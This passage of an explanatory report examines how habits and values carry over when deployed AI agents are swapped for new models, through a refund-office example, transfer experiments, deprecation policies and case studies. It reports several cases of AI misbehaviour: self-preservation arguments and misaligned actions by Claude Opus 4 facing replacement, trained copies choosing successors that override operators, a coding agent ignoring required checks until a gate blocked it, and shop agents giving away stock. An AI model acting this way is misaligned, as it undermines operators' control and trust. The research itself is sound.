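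Tang and colleagues tested the condition more thoroughly in October 2026 on two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo. They trained thousands of students on number lists from teachers that favoured an animal, and compared them with control students whose teachers had no such preference. The table gives the share of students that favoured the animal more than every control did, and the typical size of the effect among those students.

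| Teacher and student | Students that exceeded every control | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
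| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Preferences can pass between models that share neither starting weights nor the order of their training data. When both differed, 19% of students exceeded every control; by chance, that share would rarely have exceeded about 2%. But the typical rise among these students was less than one percentage point, and the strongest effects between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the student became worse at language.

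The effect may arise partly because a teacher that favours bears also uses some numbers more often than others. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. After this change, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% remained in OLMo models.

With on-policy distillation, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. This is less encouraging for a successor on a new base than it sounds, because the teacher's corrections include its probabilities for words such as "bear", even when the text never mentions one. In a related test, Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the corrections. Almost nothing then passed from one Pythia model to another more than twice its size, though some of the preference still passed when teacher and student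 were the same model.

Skills also seem hard to pass between model families. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model learned to count letters and then answered unrelated requests. A copy of the original Qwen model trained on those answers became better at counting letters, but Nemotron, a student from another family, did not. It scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control student and 9.8% for Nemotron with no added training.

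So an operator shouldn't expect a successor on a new base to learn much from an old model's unrelated work. But any capable model can learn from relevant examples, such as a thousand decisions about late claims, whether or not it shares a base with the model that made them. Ordinary prose that looks harmless may also transfer more than lists of numbers do. Tang and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which preferences passed between model families through natural-language text that the researchers had filtered.

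An old model's behaviour also doesn't fully predict how well it will teach. Tang and colleagues trained teacher models to prefer bears, using documents that praised them. When the praise was moved from the end of each document to the beginning, the teachers' preference was about as strong, but their students picked up much less of it. Two old refund models that each pay 90% of late claims could therefore produce considerably different successors.

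### The developer's written account

Human professions teach newcomers their values before their first job, and AI developers now publish documents that do something similar. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the character and values it wants Claude to have. The constitution is the final authority over the rest of Claude's training. Askell and colleagues wrote it mainly for Claude to read. They explain their reasons because they expect a model that understands a principle to handle unfamiliar situations better than one that has only learned a rule.

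Older Claude models contribute to Anthropic's constitution as well as to the training built on it. Anthropic asked them for comments on the constitution, which lists several Claude models among its authors. This is like departing clerks helping to write the training manual, except that the manual covers every office in the world and Anthropic makes the final decisions about what it says.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026) call it a "north star" and say that OpenAI continually adjusts its systems to follow it more closely. They also released a set of tests that measure how well models follow it. A successor's values therefore depend on both the text and how well the training worked.

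Developers can also change the text between versions. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment when their instructions don't address a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company added guidance on using conversations and memories as evidence of what people want and retired most of its detailed style advice.

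*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions of the spec. The firmest prohibitions were the same, but loving humanity and being curious no longer had their own sections. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI was wrong to treat them as matters of style. The principle of controlling side effects moved from the root level, which only OpenAI can change, to a level that users can override. Mowshowitz still considers the two versions similar in philosophy and practice.

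The values of a human profession usually change over many years, and people may disagree about when they changed. OpenAI changed the intended values of all its future models on a particular day by editing its Model Spec, and anyone can compare the two versions. The edit doesn't show that any model changed that day. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec and says it is exploring new ways to train them on it.

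Successors may at least know what the old constitution said. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz expects the constitution and discussion of it to spread so widely through training data that later versions of Claude, and other companies' models, will know if Anthropic changes it. But a model can know about an abandoned value without acting on it, just as a new refund agent can know that the office used to be lenient without being lenient.

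Both documents set out the developer's aims and may affect how a new model treats the habit, though neither mentions day 41. Askell and colleagues want Claude to notice "background desiderata", standards that people expect others to meet but might not think to mention. For example, someone who asks for help with a program probably doesn't want it rewritten in another programming language. A refund model with this disposition might look through the log for unwritten standards and find the leniency. Under the revised Model Spec, a model should also consider what the owner really wants, but shouldn't privately decide that and act on it, so it might ask the owner about day 41. If the log is gone, neither disposition will help the new model discover the habit.

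### Asking the old model

Old agents can leave notes, but in the earlier experiments the notes often omitted what the successor needed. An old model that is still running can fill some of these gaps, because the successor can query it about the case at hand. This requires somebody to keep the weights and let people run them. Lawfare reports that Anthropic has committed to interviewing models when it retires them and preserving their weights.

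A retired clerk gradually forgets the job, but the old refund agent, if restored with the same weights, notes and log, is in the same state a year later as on its last day. Without the notes and log, it knows nothing about the office, so an owner who wants to consult it later has to save them along with the weights.

The best use of the old agent is probably to have it decide cases. If the owner asks why it paid on day 41, it can draw only on the notes, the log and its own inclinations, and it may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision. Its decision on a new claim from a longtime customer would show the habit directly.

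The old agent could review the new agents' decisions for the first month. Suppose the office receives 100 late claims. The new agents would pay 20 of them, and the old agent would pay those 20 and 40 more. After reading five or six of the 40 disagreements, the owner would probably see the pattern and add a sentence about longtime customers to the instructions. The new agents would then get the correction a human colleague would have given them, and the old agent would never need authority to pay claims. The owner could also decide that the new agents are right.

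### What models choose for their successors

Human mentors often care how their successors do. In Lagunoff and Matsui's model, when passing on information takes effort, managers do it only if they care about their successors. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, asked AI models to make choices about hypothetical successors, which gives some indication of whether they have a similar concern.

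Hao and Ho started with five open-weight models and trained separate copies of each to hold different views of what "I" refers to. One copy was trained to treat "I" as its weights, another as a single running instance, and others as their model family, their goal or their preferences. The training for each view used 1,200 short questions and answers, none of which expressed a wish or intention. Hao and Ho then put hypothetical situations to these copies and to the original models, usually 64 times each, and recorded which of the listed options the models chose.

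In one situation, the model had developed a more capable successor and was about to retire. It could train the successor as a continuation of itself, as an independent system that put the old model's instructions above the operator's, or as an independent system that followed the operator. The original models chose a successor that followed the operator 96% of the time, a continuation 4% of the time, and one that put their own instructions first almost never. The copies trained to identify with their family, goal or preferences chose a continuation 43% to 48% of the time and a successor that put their own instructions first 8% to 17% of the time. Those trained to identify with their weights or with one running instance still chose a successor that followed the operator about 85% of the time.

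The original models were less neutral when they chose whether a successor would have their current preferences or different ones, and whether to train it to identify with them. They chose their current preferences about 98% of the time. None of the options let the operator decide, so this result doesn't contradict the first one. It may show only that models default to their current preferences when given no reason to change them.

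In another question, closer to an overnight swap, a maintainer proposed shutting the model down and giving its work to a substitute that met the requirements equally well. The original models approved 47% of the time if the substitute was identical to them and 58% if it was from an unrelated series, so they showed no preference for a successor like themselves. The copies trained to identify with their preferences approved an identical substitute 84% of the time and an unrelated one 13%.

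These experiments measure only what models choose in imaginary situations. The models had no tools and no real successors, and Hao and Ho trained each copy only once. They didn't test whether a model would write fuller notes for a successor it cared about, correct its mistakes or want it to do well. Kang and colleagues' agents all said they were strongly committed to the rules but sometimes broke them, so a stated preference about successors may not predict behaviour well either.

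An operator can instruct the old agents to write notes or decide test cases whether or not they care about their successor. A model that wanted its successor to resemble it might be a worse teacher from the owner's point of view, because it would have reason to pass on all its habits, including those the owner was replacing it to get rid of.

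## Reports from deployed systems that changed model

An old model can review its successor's decisions only while somebody still runs it. Most operators rent their models, so the provider decides when to shut the old one down.

### How long a version lasts

According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and requests to a retired model fail. The Claude 4 series models it retired in 2026 had lasted 12 to 14 months. Under OpenAI's *Deprecations* policy, customers get at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialized variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews.

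Google often redirects requests for an old version to a newer one, so the customer's software keeps running. Some of its versions were in service only very briefly. The last row of the table comes from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements. For the Claude and GPT versions, the time in service runs from the date in the version's name.

| Version | Time in service | Public notice | What happens at the end |
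|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 12 months, to August 2026 | 2 months | Requests fail |
| GPT-5 | 16 months, to December 2026 | 6 months | Requests fail |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 29 months, to January 2027 | 3 months | Requests fail |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8 weeks, to October 2026 | Same day, in Google's changelog | Google sends requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9 weeks, to December 2026 | 2 weeks | Google sends requests to Gemini 4 Carbon |

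The same model version can also be retired on different dates on different services. Microsoft, which offers other companies' models through its cloud, normally retires a model 18 months after launch and grants no extensions. On 31 March 2026 it moved customers of its standard regional service from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, more than nine months before OpenAI's shutdown date. GPT-5.1 had not been available on that service until then, so customers who wanted to test it first had to use another Microsoft service.

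Sometimes a company between the provider and the owner makes the change. Retell AI (2026), which hosts voice agents for other businesses, scheduled its customers' agents to move to new models automatically on 25 May 2026. It assigned agents on Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash the same replacement, Gemini 3.0 Flash. If the refund office had mixed those two older models so that its ten agents would sometimes disagree, the change would have put all ten on the same model.

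An office that rents a Claude model and keeps each version until retirement will replace all ten agents about once a year, on the same date. Turnover isn't much slower at a contact centre that loses 60% of its workers annually, but those workers leave throughout the year.

The owner may not notice that date. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a student whose bachelor's thesis relied on the model learned from an error message that it was no longer available. An error like that would close the refund office until somebody fixed it. If requests were redirected automatically, the office would stay open, but the owner might learn about the new agents only when longtime customers complained about refusals.

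### Retired models in storage

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of retired models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise covers every publicly released model, and any model that Anthropic uses heavily in-house from then on. But customers normally can't use the stored weights, because Anthropic retires models to limit the cost of serving them, which rises roughly in proportion to their number. The owner of the refund office therefore couldn't ask a stored model about day 41.

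Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3 and kept it available after retiring it in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paid subscribers can talk to the model, and developers can apply to use it in their own software. Anthropic hasn't promised this for other models. Some OpenAI customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep running a model after its shutdown date.

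When Anthropic interviews a retiring model, it records any preferences the model has about how the company develops future models, without committing to act on them. These preferences somewhat resemble the advice that Schotter and Sopher's players left for their successors, but they go to the developer rather than the next model.

OpenAI shuts down customers' own trained versions of a model along with the model they came from, so training a custom version doesn't necessarily let a customer keep it for longer. From 6 January 2027, OpenAI's remaining self-service training customers also can't start new training jobs. An office on that service could then no longer train a new model on a thousand of its old agents' decisions.

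### Running side by side without contact

Anthropic listed 16 active Claude versions in early December 2026, and Microsoft aims to make a replacement available about 90 days before the old model retires. So an operator who plans ahead can usually run the old and new models together for weeks or months.

In *Model Upgrade and Migration Strategy for Microsoft Foundry*, Microsoft's Nagvekar (2026) recommends replacing a model in stages. The operator sets up the new model beside the old one, tests it on a fixed set of examples, and then sends it a small share of live requests. The operator can switch back if something goes wrong.

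Old and new models run at the same time during such a rollout, but no knowledge passes between them. The operator or an automatic evaluator compares their answers. This is like an office that replaces one clerk a month while everyone works from home, so turnover is gradual but the clerks have no contact with each other.

An operator could still catch the loss of a habit by comparing the right cases. Nagvekar's sample code scores answers for relevance, support in the source material, and safe content. A polite and accurate refusal on day 41 could pass all three tests. To catch the change, the refund office would need its examples to include late claims from longtime customers and a record that it pays them.

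The two versions could influence each other if they shared a case log during the rollout. With one new agent and nine old ones, most of the decisions added to the log would be lenient, and the new agent might follow them. The old agents could also become stricter by following the new agent's decisions, though a single agent would add few cases.

Operators might have reason to limit what an old model knows about its replacement. In tests with fictional scenarios, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, especially by a model that didn't share its values. It preferred ethical means, but took misaligned actions when the test left it no other option. Anthropic has since retired that model, and the tests didn't involve handing over real work, but they are still another reason for operators not to rely entirely on an old agent to prepare its successor.

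### A software project with five configurations

Few operators have published accounts of what happened to their systems after a change of model. In *The Tribe Has to Outlive the Model*, the programmer Meiklejohn (2026) describes using five configurations of AI coding agents on one app in three weeks. The first two ran Claude Opus 4.6 with different context sizes. The next two ran OpenAI's GPT Codex 5.3 and a model called Composer 2 through the coding tool Cursor, and the last ran Claude Opus 4.7. The app's code and the written instructions for agents carried over each time.

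At the time, the project required agents to submit two extra files with every change, one describing its scope and risk and the other proving that tests had passed. An automatic gate blocked any change without them. Codex submitted both files with its first attempt and needed two saved revisions in total. On a similar task, Composer submitted only the new feature and added the two files after the gate blocked it. One of Composer's changes from that period took 23 revisions, only one of which contained the feature.

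The gate exposed the difference. Meiklejohn admits that without it, Composer would have skipped the extra files and the change would have gone through, because it looked fine. Both models were given the same instruction, in bold, that the files were not optional. The tasks weren't identical, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that the models responded differently to the instruction.

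Meiklejohn concludes that a project's continuity comes from the people and conventions around its agents. Anything that has to survive the next model must be in the project's files. The most useful rules in those files record specific accidents. For example, Meiklejohn banned database triggers, which run commands automatically when data changes, after they had interfered with repairs to the app's timestamps.

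The ban on creating triggers has stayed in the file through every configuration since. Meiklejohn expects next month's model to obey it, but didn't test whether a model would create a trigger if the rule were removed. Meiklejohn also argues elsewhere that written rules usually don't change an agent's behaviour. The gate is better evidence for relying on conventions than the ban's continued presence in the file, because the gate blocked the work of a model that ignored its instructions.

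Meiklejohn later removed the gate because, in its last hundred runs, it hadn't caught any problem that the ordinary tests would have missed. On this account, the rules worth keeping refer to a past event and take effort to follow only when an agent is about to repeat it. Keeping only these rules would tend to leave out the habits that Mannheim thought people pass on without reflection, such as the leniency on day 41.

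### Letting an agent carry out the upgrade

When a team at Google Cloud swaps models, it also rewrites the instructions to suit the new model, whereas most swaps leave the instructions unchanged. *Three lessons in accelerating foundation model upgrades* (Mani and Liu, 2026) describes an AI agent that does this work in "hours instead of months".

One of its users was a team that dubbed videos. Their translations had to keep the original meaning and take the same time to speak, so they had trained a special model. They gave the upgrade agent their old prompt and examples with known correct answers. The agent repeatedly revised the prompt and tested the results until a newer model could do the job without special training.

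The examples preserved the team's goal here, because the model, its training and the prompt's wording could all change as long as the answers stayed right. In the refund office, the same method could restore the leniency under almost any capable model if the examples included late claims that the old agents had paid. If they included only the 30-day rule and routine claims, the upgrade agent could produce a prompt that scored perfectly on them but refused every customer who claimed on day 41.

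Mani and Liu recommend replacing human reviewers with automatic raters, which are themselves AI models. This saves time but removes people who might have noticed a change that nobody had thought to test for. Both work for Google and are promoting its products, and they give no measurements of how well the dubbing worked before and after the upgrade. Their account shows that the method is possible but gives little evidence of how reliably it preserves behaviour.

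### A shop that stayed generous

Anthropic has let Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with help from the company Andon Labs. In the first phase, the shopkeeper, called Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money, partly because it gave discounts indiscriminately and handed out free items. *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, when Claudius ran on Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared in that phase.

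The improvement may not be due to the new models. Anthropic also revised the instructions and added customer-tracking software, better web search and two more agents. It kept adjusting the system throughout, so the phases had no clear boundary. The customers, who were staff, also grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals. Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. It describes such procedures as "a kind of institutional memory".

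Claudius remained so eager to please after the changes of model that staff could still talk it into bad deals, although Anthropic was trying to fix this. Anthropic suspects that the trait came from training the models to be helpful. If so, each new version already had it, and Claudius didn't need to learn it from old notes. This is a rare example from a working system of a habit that may have persisted because successive versions had similar training. An owner can't choose which habits persist this way, and this one lost the shop money.

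Adding a manager didn't solve the problem. Anthropic created a chief executive agent, Seymour Cash, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. When Claudius asked to treat a customer leniently, Cash agreed about eight times as often as it refused. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks this is why they shared many blind spots. In the refund office, a supervisor running on the same model as the ten agents might also fail to notice that they had all become too strict.

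People noticed these failures and did much to keep the shop stable. They delivered and shelved the goods, and intervened when the agents got into trouble. Once, a staff member had to tell the agents that US law banned the onion contract they were about to make. With such attentive people around, a shop could keep its purpose through several changes of model even if the agents themselves retained little from one model to the next.

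### A group that models join and leave

Turnover in the AI Village is more like human staff turnover. In this long-running public project, the organization AI Digest has agents on various models work together, usually on a new goal each week. According to AI Digest's *How the AI Village works*, agents rarely leave. Most that do leave because the developer has shut down their model, though the organizers have also removed a few that struggled with the software or disrupted the others.

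AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire* reports that agents wrote farewell messages for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the group's longest-serving member, after 293 days. Claude Sonnet 4.6 joined the next day, which was Claude 3.7 Sonnet's last, so the two overlapped by one day. Most of the other agents stayed, so the newcomer could have learned the group's practices from them after Claude 3.7 Sonnet left.

It is less clear whether newcomers learn much this way. According to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, the Village's agents write guides for new members but fail to direct them to the guides. They also keep exhaustive records that they don't go back to. The article compares this with TerraLingua, a simulated world in which agents could leave written artifacts for others. Information became more stable over time when later agents read and reworked the artifacts,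 but unused artifacts did little to create a collective memory.

Agents sometimes need a person to get their records organized. In AI Digest's *Village Echoes*, a person asked the agents to remove duplication from their shared files, and the agents reduced the files to one current operating document. Claude Fable 5 joined the same afternoon and went through onboarding. A newcomer is more likely to find one current document than the right guide among hundreds. For the same reason, the refund office has good reason to put its rule about longtime customers in the instructions.

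The Village isn't a good test of goal continuity, because people set a new goal most weeks. AI Digest is more interested in whether a culture emerges and how it changes over many months. AI models write the daily summaries, which AI Digest warns may contain mistakes, so the summaries are more useful for finding events to investigate than for measuring how faithfully new members adopt old practices.

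### Users who wanted the old model back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Business and education customers could use it in their customized versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and developers could still use it in their own software. Many users noticed that the model had changed without running tests, even though the ChatGPT service continued. A movement to preserve GPT-4o was already active in late 2025, when OpenAI announced that it would withdraw one version of the model from developers.

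Loyalty to an old model doesn't prove that it was better. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's view that users' campaign to keep the model was evidence of a problem, because the model had become so good at catering to people that they resisted its retirement. People who campaign for a model are also not a representative sample of its users. But they are the most likely to notice a change, just as longtime customers would be the first to notice if a refund office became stricter. Neither group can settle whether the owner wanted the old behaviour.

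Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* gives users practical advice for such changes. They can compare the old and new models on conversations that matter to them, let the new one search their past chats, or ask Claude to review the conversations they valued most and write instructions for itself. The refund office could use the last method by giving the new model the late claims its predecessor had paid and asking it to write the missing rule, which the owner would then approve or reject. Anthropic acknowledges that these methods can't fully reproduce the experience of using a particular model.

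### Whether the model is the agent

Zhao and Zhao propose "runtime-independent persistent agents" (RIPA), which persist through their identity record, memory and code, whichever model runs them. They contrast this with a common shorthand that treats an agent as a model plus its harness, the software that lets it use tools. In their view, the shorthand explains what produces an agent's behaviour at a given moment but not what makes it the same agent next year. The identity record includes the agent's values, but somebody with the authority can revise them. An agent can therefore keep its identity under RIPA while its goals change, as Simmel's groups could.

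Zhao and Zhao tested whether an agent's records and code survive a move. They moved an established agent from a laptop to a desktop and back, then changed its harness and switched its model from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Finally, they moved its conversations from Slack to Telegram. Its identity record, memory and code version were intact afterwards, as were the numbers of 22 past tasks.

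In another test, agents began a small calculation in OpenAI's Codex, finished it on another system, Muse, and returned to Codex. All five ordinary round trips succeeded at the first attempt, as did five comparison runs that never changed system. A person supervised the whole series. Each task was to add a few numbers and multiply the total, so the right answer didn't depend on the model. Zhao and Zhao accept that their results don't show that an agent behaves the same way after a move.

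People who fought to keep GPT-4o seem to have held something closer to the opposite view, that they had been talking to the model itself. In its interviews with retiring models, Anthropic also treats each model as having its own character and preferences, although the company is unsure whether models have moral status. Meiklejohn's experience gives a more practical reason to care about the model. Codex and Composer worked from the same code and instructions, so under RIPA they could count as one agent before and after an authorized swap. Yet one completed the required paperwork at once, while the other waited for the gate to block it.

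For the refund office, RIPA settles who inherits an old agent's promises and its authority to pay. Day 41 is harder because the new agents might inherit a written value but not act on it. The owner could write "keep good customers" into the identity record, and a careful migration would preserve the sentence exactly. But in Kang and colleagues' experiment, a stored description of an agent's values clearly changed the behaviour of only one of three models, so the owner would still have to check how the new agents handled the next late claim.
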